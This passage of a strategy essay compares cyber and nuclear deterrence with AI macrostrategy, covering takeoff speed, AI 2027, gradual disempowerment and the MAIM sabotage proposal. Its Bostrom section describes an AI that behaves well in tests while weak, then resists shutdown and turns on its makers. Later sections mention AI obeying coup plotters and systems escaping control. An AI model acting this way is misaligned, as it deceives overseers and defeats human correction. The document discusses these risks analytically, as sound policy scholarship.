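Data theft is hard to deter. Suppose stolen data are worth 1 to a hacker's government, and the victim identifies the thief and responds one time in ten, inflicting a loss of 5. The expected loss is 0.5, so a theft with a 90 percent chance of success, and therefore an expected gain of 0.9, is worth attempting. The victim could threaten to inflict a loss of more than 10, but few governments would believe such a threat over one theft.

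Nye (2017), in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace*, argued that deterrence could still work in other ways. He thought the nuclear analogy was misleading because nuclear deterrence aims to prevent every attack, which nobody expects of cyber deterrence. Good defences can deter even an anonymous attacker (deterrence by denial), as can taboos and entanglement, where the attacker would suffer from the damage too. In the example, defences that cut the chance of success to 40 percent reduce the expected gain to 0.4, so the theft is no longer worthwhile. But this assumes that the victim also punishes failed attempts. If it punishes only successful ones, the expected penalty falls to 0.2 and the theft is still worthwhile.

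### Persistent engagement

The main challenge to deterrence came from Michael Fischerkeller, a researcher at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Richard Harknett, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati. They proposed replacing it with "persistent engagement" in *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017). Fischerkeller's summary of the argument, *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), explains that deterrence tries to avoid contact with an opponent by threatening force. Networks connect everyone, so contact is constant and can't be avoided. Skilled attackers can also hide who they are and gain much through acts well short of war. A state should therefore operate continuously against its rivals' hackers, and the rivals would learn from these encounters what behaviour it will tolerate.

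Harknett told C4ISRNET in 2017 that he was "fighting a paradigm", but within a year he had persuaded Cyber Command, the most important audience for the idea. Cyber Command published a new vision based on it in March 2018, and Harknett had been consulted on the document, according to the National Security Archive (2018). Few nuclear strategists saw their ideas become policy so fast. Emily Goldman, a strategist at Cyber Command, later wrote *Cyber Persistence Theory* with the two men.

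The new theory attacks deterrence, but its account of how rivals settle on limits without negotiating comes from Schelling's golden-age work on tacit bargaining. Constant contact, however, is probably a core concept in its own right, since even critics of persistent engagement now use it to describe the problem.

Supporters can point to some successes. According to Ferren's *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China's Threat*, Cyber Command dismantled Islamic State's online propaganda network, countered Russian interference in elections and disrupted ransomware gangs. The theorists also expected most cyber operations to stay below the level of armed conflict, and early evidence from Ukraine had not contradicted them, according to a War on the Rocks review of their book.

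China has been a much harder opponent. In early 2024 American authorities disrupted a network of hijacked devices used by Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that had broken into American infrastructure. An American intelligence official later told The Record that the group had "really failed" to keep its hidden access. But Kapko (2026) reports in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* that after the 2024 operation the group relied more on short chains of hijacked devices, which it sets up and takes down every day. It can build a new chain in under two minutes. Researchers at the telecoms company Lumen have notified hundreds of victims since they first identified this activity.

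That speed matters greatly for persistent engagement. If the United States destroys a network every sixty days and the owner takes thirty days to rebuild it, the network is down half the time. If it destroys one every day but the owner takes two minutes to rebuild it, the network is down about 0.1 percent of the time.

In *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium* (2026), Jason Healey and Jack Snyder found no obvious fall in hostile activity and no sign of stability eight years after Cyber Command adopted the strategy. They think officials who follow the theory have no way to recognise failure, because continued attacks are treated as a reason to do more of the same. They also expect each side to regard its own operations as acceptable and the other's as provocations. Schelling's model of mutual alarm shows how this could lead to escalation. If each side perceives every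 operation as 50% larger than intended and responds with one of that perceived size, the fifth operation will be about five times as large as the first.

No such spiral has happened yet, so the critics' fears are unconfirmed. The record doesn't confirm the theorists' hopes either. Healey and Snyder suggest that the great powers' general caution has kept cyber conflict limited, and no one can observe how many attacks there would have been without persistent engagement.

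Deterrence has done no better. In *The Cyber Gap* (September 2026), Ferren, Segal and Doshi concluded that American attempts to deter China had not changed its behaviour and that offensive operations had not meaningfully reduced its capacity. The best evidence for political pressure comes from China's theft of commercial secrets, which Healey and Snyder say fell steeply after the Obama administration made it a central issue between the two governments. Ferren says the limit Washington tried to set in 2015 did not hold. They could both be right if the thefts fell and then rose again.

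Experts still disagree about what to do. A US commission recommended "layered cyber deterrence" in 2020, as *What is the Future of Cyber Deterrence?* (2022) recounts. In Britain, RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* recommends tailoring deterrence to each opponent, while another RUSI author says the British government's 2025 defence review fits persistence theory. Ferren wants better defences above all. By contrast, DiMolfetta reported in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (September 2026) that the Pentagon's next strategy would emphasise offensive operations.

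### Three fields compared

| | Air power, 1917–45 | Nuclear strategy, since 1945 | Cyber strategy, since about 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technological change | Fast | Fastest before the mid-1960s | Fast throughout |
| Evidence | Little before 1939, then a great deal | None from nuclear war, some from crises and archives | Plenty from small attacks, none from a cyber war |
| Demand for advice | Strong, mainly from air forces | Strong in the 1950s, weaker after Vietnam, strong again by 1980 | Strong and growing |
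| Core concepts | Most by about 1935 | Most by about 1961 | Mostly borrowed, with constant contact added in 2017 |
| Agreement | High before the war | Low | Low |

Fast technological change doesn't seem to be enough to keep strategists developing new concepts. It probably helps, since nuclear strategists had their best ideas while the hydrogen bomb, the long-range missile and the missile submarine were being introduced. But cyber technology has changed at least as fast since 2011, and strategists have added perhaps one core concept. In the 1930s, radar undermined the central assumption of air power theory, and most theorists continued as before.

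The kind of evidence seems to matter more than the amount. Nye was right that cyber attacks would supply plenty of evidence, but most of it concerns how attackers break in. Soesanto argues in *Cyber Deterrence Revisited* that, apart from persistent engagement, thinking about cyber deterrence has made little progress because researchers cannot see operational data. They also know little about why a foreign government called off an attack or never tried one. The bombing survey's researchers could answer their questions because Germany had surrendered and its records were open. Much of the progress in nuclear strategy after 1965 also came from opened archives.

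Demand for advice better explains why theories appear quickly than whether they are right. The Tactical School's doctrine gave airmen a reason to have their own service, and persistent engagement gave Cyber Command a reason to ask for more authority. In both cases, people inside the organisation helped write the theory. This is a reason to want the tests of failure that Healey and Snyder say persistent engagement lacks, though it doesn't make the theory wrong. The RAND study of bomber bases shows that a client can also pay for unwelcome advice. Wohlstetter's team told the Air Force that its plan was bad, and supported this with costs and distances that the Air Force could check.

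These comparisons can't establish what causes a plateau. Three causes, each either strong or weak, can combine in eight ways, and three fields cover at most three of them. The fields are also all military, mostly American and famous, and they influenced one another, since Brodie studied Douhet and the cyber strategists borrowed from Schelling. Even if all three had clearly reached a plateau, that would be weak evidence of a general tendency. If only 37 percent of such fields plateaued, three chosen at random would all have done so about one time in twenty. But one counterexample is enough to refute a rule, and air power is a counterexample to the rule that a field has finished its work once its experts agree.

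## How has AI macrostrategy developed since 2014?

AI macrostrategy has about twelve years of steady work behind it, enough to compare with the early years of nuclear strategy. But no event has yet tested the field the way the Second World War tested air power theory.

### The founding concepts

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) did for AI roughly what Brodie's *The Absolute Weapon* had done for the atomic bomb. Bostrom, a philosopher who ran the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, assembled mostly older ideas into one argument. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good had predicted that a machine able to design better machines would start an "intelligence explosion". In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, Stephen Omohundro and others had explained why such a machine might be dangerous.

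Bostrom held that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. Such a system might behave well while it was weak and turn on its makers once it could win, so good behaviour in tests would prove little.

Bostrom then asked how fast AI would improve once it came near human level, a period he called the takeoff. His formula was

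speed of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the next improvement is to find. Once the system does this work itself, each improvement adds to the effort, so progress accelerates unless improvements get harder just as quickly.

The speed of the takeoff determines how much a lead matters. If one project is six months ahead of the next and the takeoff lasts six weeks, the leader finishes before its rival starts. If the takeoff lasts ten years, the same lead covers only a twentieth of it. Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let a project dominate the world.

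### Untangling the questions

The book left strategists with large questions that nobody knew how to study. By 2017 many people around Bostrom's institute thought the field first needed to "disentangle" these into smaller questions that ordinary specialists could answer, and some named Schelling as a model. They trusted only three or four recommendations to governments, such as paying for safety research and avoiding arms races. They preferred to wait on other matters, such as whether a country should have a national AI laboratory, because laws are hard to reverse.

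Some of their colleagues objected that less careful people would make policy in the meantime. Others doubted that clever outsiders could work out how a government or company behaves just by thinking, when someone with years of experience there might dismiss their theories in minutes. Nuclear strategists had made the mistake of theorizing this way about command and control.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who had studied the causes of war, gave the field more structure in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018), which divided it into the technical landscape, politics and ideal governance. He compared these to parts of planning a new city: the price and strength of steel, the conflicting interests of developers and residents, and the masterplan. He also drew attention to dangers that could arise even if AI systems did what they were told, such as lasting totalitarian rule and competition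 that forces people to give up things they value.

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed "nearcasting", which means answering strategic questions on the assumption that transformative AI arrives soon, in a world much like today's. In his main example, a fictional company called Magma expects to build transformative AI within about a year, using familiar training methods. Strategists can then ask what Magma should test, whom it should tell and what it should do about competitors. Nearcasting was more a new method than a new concept, and it made the problem concrete, much as Wohlstetter's team did when it studied the B-47 and its actual bases. But the answers may be useless if transformative AI arrives in some other way.

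### The burst of 2024–26

*Situational Awareness* (June 2024), by Leopold Aschenbrenner, made the state central to the argument. He estimated that computing power and the efficiency of algorithms were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, which together gives a factor of ten a year, or 10,000 in four years. He thought this growth made AGI by 2027 plausible. He concluded that the weights of an advanced model, the numbers a spy would copy to steal it, were a matter of national security. He also expected the US government to eventually run an AGI project itself.

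The following April, Daniel Kokotajlo, also formerly of OpenAI, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario told month by month. It depends on what they called the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how much faster research goes with AI's help than without it. A year's progress takes eight months with a multiplier of 1.5 and about a week with a multiplier of 50, which their fictional company reaches in late 2027.

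Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought in 2025, asked when this process would become self-reinforcing. They defined r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

| r | Time taken by the fifth doubling |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months |
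| 1.0 | 6 months |
| 1.5 | 2.4 months |
| 2.0 | 1.5 months |

Progress speeds up if r is above one and slows down if it is below. Schelling's model of mutual alarm had a similar threshold. Estimates of r fall on both sides of one, and a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress even if r is high.

Forethought also added coups to the list of dangers. Davidson and two colleagues argued in 2025 that a small group, such as a company's leaders, could use AI to seize control of a country. Coups have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they can refuse, but AI systems that obey only the plotters would remove that obstacle.

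*Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), by Jan Kulveit and five co-authors, argues that if AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, people could lose their influence bit by bit, even if nobody plans it and no AI rebels. A government funded by taxes on wages has to keep its workers educated and reasonably content, whereas one funded by taxes on data centres has much less need to. A common reply is that people with loyal AI advisers would foresee this and prevent it. That might work for any one person, but a society could see the trend and still fail to stop it if every firm and government that held back lost out to those that didn't.

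In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected the premise of most of this work. They objected to treating AI as something like a separate species and compared it with electricity and the internet, which were transformative but still "normal" in their sense. They expected organisations to take decades to absorb AI, which would leave time to adapt. On this view, strategy should focus on making society resilient instead of on who reaches superintelligence first.

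### RAND returns to the subject

In December 2023 RAND began an initiative on the geopolitics of AGI. Mitre and Predd write in *On the Geopolitics of AGI* that its main question is how the US government should respond if AGI emerges. They acknowledge that nobody knows when or whether it will, but think that ignoring the possibility would leave the country "intellectually bankrupt" if it did. The initiative, now a centre, brings together technologists, economists, diplomats and philosophers, a mix similar to RAND's in the 1940s, when John Williams worked there. It also uses some of the same methods.

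Game theory is one of them. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games and finds that shared, accumulating dangers could create conditions for cooperation. This is because a country that expects its rival to hold back should race only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is below Ellsberg's critical risk threshold. But if the rival is racing anyway, most of the danger exists whatever the country does, so it has much less reason to stop.

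RAND also relies on exercises in which officials and experts play out a crisis. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports hundreds of these "Day After" games, and *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 of them about economic disruption. These games can reveal what a government has failed to prepare for, but they are poor evidence of what AI will do, because the designers decide that in advance.

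Frelinger and Mueller's "rideout" strategy is the closest the centre has come to a new concept. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter opponents' AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race or slow it down. This is recognisably the second-strike idea, applied to protecting a country's freedom of action instead of its bombers.

### Are there still new concepts?

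Applying the concept test to work less than two years old involves a lot of guessing, because the test depends on which ideas later analysts turn out to need.

| Idea | Year | Earlier version | New core concept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff speed and decisive strategic advantage | 2014 | Good's intelligence explosion, 1965 | Yes |
| Nearcasting | 2022 | Scenario planning | No, a method |
| R&D multiplier and r | 2025 | Bostrom's formula, 2014 | No, a measurement |
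| Slow adoption as a brake | 2025 | Economists' work on electricity | Borrowed |
| Gradual disempowerment | 2025 | Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like*, 2019 | Yes |
| Coups by people who control AI | 2025 | Dafoe's warning about totalitarian rule, 2018 | Probably |
| Rideout | 2026 | Second-strike capability | Too early to say |

That makes perhaps two new core concepts in the twelve years after *Superintelligence*, or one every six years. Nuclear strategists produced one about every year and a half between 1954 and 1961, and about one every twenty years afterwards. The rate for AI strategy falls between those two, though its recent additions arrived close together. Much of the other work in this recent burst gave numerical estimates and dates in response to Bostrom's questions, which he could not do in 2014 because the systems didn't exist.

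### Do the experts agree?

They disagree even about what a strategy should aim for. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) set out six archetypal strategies for the United States, each with a different aim: keep the lead in AI technology, spread its use through the American economy, become the hub of the world's AI networks, make AI safe, share its benefits among Americans, or share them with the world. Some of these aims conflict. For example, a country that wants the world to depend on its chips has to sell them widely, which makes it harder to keep its lead. Mazarr and Agachi recommend starting with steps that would make sense under any strategy, and note that a comprehensive strategy has received little attention.

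Some disagreements about aims come from disagreements about facts. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a set of RAND games about a race between two huge AI projects. The players' advice depended on how they defined AGI and whether they believed the first country to reach it would gain a lasting advantage. Bostrom had raised the question of lasting advantage in 2014.

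RAND's *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) argues that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way of living with it that leaves people meaningful control over their future, and enough stability among rival powers to develop it. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai translated the report. In his introduction to the translation, Yuan (2026) singles out the claim that the United States and China both want to avoid futures in which they can no longer decide their own course. People who want to win the race and people who want to stop it could both accept this. But nuclear strategists all accepted "stability" too, and that agreement never settled how many missiles to build.

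*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) is a joint article by writers from both sides of a debate about the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027* expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while *AI as Normal Technology* expects gradual, year-on-year growth. Both sides nevertheless agreed that nobody had solved alignment and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad.

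A year later the sceptics had moved a little. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. They still think that people and organisations will set the pace of change. They chart people in the field by how seriously they take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles to its use. Many heads of AI companies appear close to some of their fiercest critics, because both groups assume superintelligence would easily overcome the obstacles. They say few people work in the quadrant where both the potential and the obstacles are taken seriously.

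Evidence could narrow this dispute, which was never possible with Snow and Kahn's dispute over nuclear war. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan plan to test repeatedly whether AI agents can do open-ended AI research, and report that expert reviewers rejected the first papers the agents wrote. If reviewers accept later papers, the sceptics will have less reason to expect a slow transition, but the dispute over aims will remain.

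### Has anyone acted on the theory?

The clearest recent case is at Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on its risks can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

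The delay is better evidence of influence than a speech, because the company gives something up by waiting. Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up half of Anthropic's lead. Earlier strategic writing, including one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, had already made the case for slowing down near dangerous capabilities. But Amodei says he was convinced partly by how fast AI had advanced since the summer, so the argument seems to have changed nothing until there was new evidence for it.

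Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve the next one, but this may not change much. Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and his colleagues estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and therefore an agreement with China. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also wants new laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing in general. For the speed limit, Amodei would have the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days (Parekh, 2026).

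In 2019 Saif Khan, a researcher at Georgetown University, argued that the United States and its allies should restrict exports of chip-making equipment to keep China dependent on them for advanced chips. He later worked at the White House, and in October 2022 the United States restricted sales of both the equipment and the most powerful AI chips to China. As with Kaufmann and McNamara, it is hard to say how much Khan changed the policy. The policy was also reversible. In December 2025 Donald Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip than the rules had allowed.

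### Money, data and successors

The Air Force funded early RAND, owned the bombers and could act on RAND's advice. RAND's AGI centre is funded by RAND's operating income and by gifts. RAND names Good Ventures, Longview and Open Philanthropy among the donors, and says that donors have no influence over its findings. The centre therefore doesn't depend on the kind of client that fell out with RAND in the 1960s. But none of these donors could provide data comparable to the B-47's range tables, or order anyone to move a base.

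AI companies hold most of the equivalent data, such as how their unreleased models behave and how much of their research AI already does. RAND's analysts in the 1950s could get clearances, but most AI strategists outside the companies see only what the companies publish, which is one reason for Amodei's proposal about outside evaluators. Strategists inside the companies see much more, but they work for companies whose conduct the field studies.

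Universities have supported AI macrostrategy no more reliably than they supported Brodie. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024, after the faculty it belonged to had for years stopped it from hiring or raising money. Many newcomers now train in fellowships lasting a few months instead of doctoral programmes. This trains people faster but leaves them little time for a study like R-266, which took three years. Companies and governments hire the field's most successful people, as McNamara hired analysts from RAND. Dafoe went to DeepMind in 2021 and Karnofsky to Anthropic in 2025. Jade Leung, who had worked with Dafoe on AI governance, went to OpenAI and then to the British government's AI Safety Institute.

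Some established scholars have also entered the field. RAND's collection on the AGI race includes work by Fearon, who developed the idea of the commitment problem, and Vaynman, who studied why arms control is rare. Future AI systems may also take over some of the research, since some strategists propose leaving questions about the distant stages of AI development to them. If there is an even chance that those systems will do a hundred times more work on a question before anyone needs the answer, human work on it today loses about half its expected value, which is a reason to do less of that work but not to stop.

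### 1946, 1960 or 1970?

Matching the calendars doesn't show how far the field has come, because the answer depends on when one starts counting.

| AI event | Nuclear event | Nuclear equivalent of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT, 2022 | Hiroshima, 1945 | 1949 |
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | *The Absolute Weapon*, 1946 | 1958 |
| Yudkowsky co-founds the first institute on the subject, 2000 | *The Absolute Weapon*, 1946 | 1972 |

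A pessimist would do better to compare AI macrostrategy today to nuclear strategy in 1980 than in 1970. By 1980, nuclear strategy had revived but was producing few new concepts. The best argument for 1970 is that AI macrostrategy's most useful concepts were in print by 2014, and much of the work since has refined them. Its leading thinkers have also left for companies and governments. But in 1970 nuclear strategy was about to lose money and public interest, while both are growing in AI.

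Those who compare AI macrostrategy today to nuclear strategy in 1960 can point to the recent burst of work. Strategists from several disciplines are publishing quickly, governments have begun to hire them, and RAND is applying game theory to a new arms race. One group of strategists has proposed a form of deterrence for superintelligence. By this comparison, the field has a few more productive years before it slows.

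The argument for comparing AI macrostrategy today to nuclear strategy in 1946 is that AI strategists still lack methods that can settle questions. Brodie knew then that the purpose of armed forces had changed, but no one showed which bases would fail and what the alternatives would cost until the RAND study R-266. Estimates of r (the returns to AI software research) and the R&D multiplier (how much AI speeds up AI research) are attempts at that kind of analysis, but they are too uncertain to decide between rival plans.

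AI macrostrategy is probably about where nuclear strategy was in 1960 in its understanding of the danger of losing control of a single very powerful system. People have studied that danger since before 2014, and the main concepts seem to be in place. The field is closer to where nuclear strategy was in 1946 on how people could keep their influence in a society that no longer needs their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* named that problem in 2025, but nobody has yet worked out what a solution would require, in the way that Wohlstetter set out six hurdles a retaliatory force had to clear.

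## What happens when nuclear deterrence is used as a model for superintelligence?

The most direct attempt to reuse nuclear theory for AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed standoff in which states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI). They modelled the name on mutual assured destruction (MAD), which makes MAIM a good test of how well nuclear concepts apply to AI.

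### Who threatens what

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if one country came close to building superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project first, because they would find either possible outcome intolerable. The country might keep control of the system and soon have weapons that let it dominate everyone else, perhaps even by disarming its nuclear rivals, or it might lose control and put every country in danger. A government that expects its project to be disabled has less reason to try to build superintelligence.

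Spies would first find out what a rival is building, and then insiders or hackers would quietly sabotage its training runs. If that failed, the saboteur could openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then physically attack the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that states can already do most of this. The largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks against them.

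The 2025 paper treated the standoff as largely in place. In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article for general readers, MAIM's proponents predicted only that it would become the default as nations became aware of it. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney complain that they cannot tell whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. It seems to be both, since its supporters think data centres are vulnerable now and want governments to keep them that way.

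To make the standoff stable, they propose that governments agree on what kinds of project would provoke sabotage and how that sabotage would escalate. Governments would also build large data centres far from cities, avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals take it as a provocation, and eventually let each other verify what the chips are doing.

### How MAIM differs from MAD

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
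| What each side threatens | The other's cities | The other's most advanced AI project |
| When it carries out the threat | After a nuclear attack | Before a rival has superintelligence |
| Trigger | Incoming warheads | AI that does AI research without people |
| What must stay vulnerable | Cities | AI projects |
| Can the target be hidden or rebuilt? | Not hidden, and rebuilt only over decades | Possibly both |
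| How long the standoff should last | No fixed end | "Some years" |

The most important difference is that mutual assured destruction (MAD) depends on first strikes failing, while Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires one to succeed. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, therefore argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War standoff (Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*). MAIM is closer to counterforce, which targets an enemy's weapons, than to assured destruction.

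Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works by pre-emption, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They think critics waste their time checking it against MAD's assumptions. That is a fair defence of MAIM's logic, but it means the nuclear record no longer offers the reassurance that MAIM's name implies. The Iranian precedent is also not very reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both do.

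### When has a rival crossed the line?

A nuclear attack is hard to mistake for anything else, but progress towards superintelligence comes in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem". Under Ellsberg's critical-risk rule, a country backs down only when the chance of punishment is higher than it will accept, so it may keep going if each small step seems unlikely to be punished.

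Suppose reaching superintelligence is worth 100 to a country, stopping at an agreed line is worth 60, and losing its project to sabotage leaves it with 0. It should stop if it puts the chance of successful sabotage above 40 percent. If its rival has a 90 percent chance of attacking, and an attack has an 80 percent chance of working, the chance of successful sabotage is 72 percent and the threat deters the country. But the rival may not notice in time that the country has crossed the line. The rival may also sabotage a project that never crossed the line, which makes stopping less attractive.

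| The rival's mistakes | Chance of successful sabotage after crossing | Value of stopping | Critical risk | Does the threat deter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 60 | 40% | Yes |
| Misses half of all crossings | 36% | 60 | 40% | No |
| Wrecks 30% of projects that stopped | 72% | 42 | 58% | Yes |
| Both | 36% | 42 | 58% | No |

If the rival acted on weaker evidence, it would miss fewer projects that cross the threshold but wreck more that haven't. Schelling found the same trade-off in warning systems in 1958. Better intelligence would reduce both kinds of mistake, but *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that reliably monitoring a rival's progress is harder than MAIM's proponents admit.

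Hendrycks and Khoja do draw a line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. They would treat this as grounds for sabotage. David Abecassis, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that under most projections it would take months to years, and that governments with good verification could agree on an earlier line. Neither answer fully deals with the slicing problem. If AI does 80 percent of a company's research this year and 95 percent next year, outsiders may not be able to tell when the remaining people stopped making a difference.

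They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have never specified which cyberattack on the power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested where the line is. In the example, a vague threat would work as long as the country thought the chance of successful sabotage was above 40 percent. But everyone would know if the grid went down, even if they were unsure how Washington would respond. With AI, it is also uncertain whether anything has happened that calls for a response.

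### Would sabotage be bad enough?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary on the proposal, argues that the threat of sabotage adds little because a country loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged. Ellsberg's rule supports this. If sabotage leaves the country with the same 60 it would get by stopping, its critical risk is 100 percent and no threat of sabotage can deter it. If sabotage leaves it with 50, because it has also wasted money and time, the critical risk is still 80 percent.

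The damage may also be temporary. A company can copy a model to another site and rebuild a data centre. If each attack delays a project by three months and the saboteur can attack only once a year, the project still makes nine months of progress a year.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a rival determined to race. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, and might choose a safer route to superintelligence if other states reserved their worst threats for the riskiest routes. If it ignored every warning, other states would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". Those steps presumably include war, which MAIM is meant to prevent, so by that point it would have failed.

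The threat may not be believable either. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues doubt that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to become more willing to act, and to excuse such acts by others, as they grasp what superintelligence would mean. Whether that happens in time depends on how early the danger becomes obvious. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds that the plan in its present form falls short of the standard requirements of deterrence: a clear red line, a credible threat and a severe enough penalty.

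Attribution is a smaller problem than some critics suggest because, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows who did it. But a government that cannot identify the saboteur might retaliate against the wrong country, or mistake an ordinary engineering failure for an attack.

### Deterrence as a way of buying time

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) are more sympathetic to deterrence than most critics, but they doubt that it could last. Better algorithms and chips do not depend on any one data centre, so sabotage would slow AI progress without stopping it. Eventually developers might train dangerous systems on scattered computers that would be hard to find.

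Defences could improve too. If AI systems became good at fixing security flaws, hackers might no longer be able to damage a well-defended project. A government could then threaten only missile strikes, and might launch one against a data centre it wrongly believed was training a dangerous system. Deterrence would also require everyone to understand the arrangement beforehand, but in a nuclear crisis someone is likely to have missed the message. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a long standoff might encourage governments to build AI systems that seek power over an adversary, which could make those systems harder to control.

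They still do not reject deterrence, because an unrestrained race could also end in nuclear war, and they cannot say whether deterrence or a race is more likely to cause one. Deterrence might at least give researchers more time to make AI safe. They would consider it most seriously if there were strong evidence that a catastrophe or one country's permanent domination was imminent.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that many objections to MAIM are really objections to building superintelligence in a race. They are partly right, because governments will fear a rival's breakthrough, and may misjudge it, whether or not anyone has a theory of sabotage. But the advice to leave AI projects exposed to sabotage is unique to MAIM, and other strategists advise the opposite.

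### Protecting the data centres

RAND's Rideout strategy, by Frelinger and Mueller, applies the second-strike idea to the American AI industry. The strategy is meant to make the industry harder to disrupt, rather than to win the race. A year earlier, Mueller had co-written RAND's critique of MAIM.

Mazarr calls his version "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society for AI-assisted attacks and accidents. He also proposes dispersing, concealing and hardening the projects. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small advances, in some fields well before others, so that no single moment gives one country complete dominance. On that view, the main dangers are separate incidents, such as a terrorist's engineered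 pathogen or a system that escapes control, and bombing a rival's data centres would not prevent most of them.

A promise not to attack is least reliable when a country most wants to break it, which is Fearon's commitment problem. Mazarr concedes that Washington and Beijing trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough. His plan also conflicts with itself, because each side would need to learn more about the other's projects while hiding its own. Nuclear powers managed to do both with submarines, which satellites could count in port but nobody could find at sea. Perhaps governments could declare how many chips they own without revealing where each one is being used, but Mazarr doesn't work this out.

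The larger difficulty is that a protected data centre has more uses than a protected missile. Hardening a silo mostly preserves the ability to retaliate, because the missile inside can only sit there or be fired, whereas a hardened data centre can also train the next model. Wildeford and Delaney describe hardening and secrecy as part of a possible American strategy for rejecting MAIM and keeping the option of a bid for victory. A Chinese observer could not easily tell that strategy from Rideout.

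Surviving sabotage would also not help a country catch up if it had fallen behind. If progress is gradual, a country six months behind can still defend itself, and Mazarr's advice is better than MAIM's. If a recursion turns a six-month lead into an overwhelming one, a well-protected second-place project may be of very little use. The dispute over deterrence is therefore largely about the speed of takeoff, an older dispute that nuclear history cannot settle.

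### A model of the race

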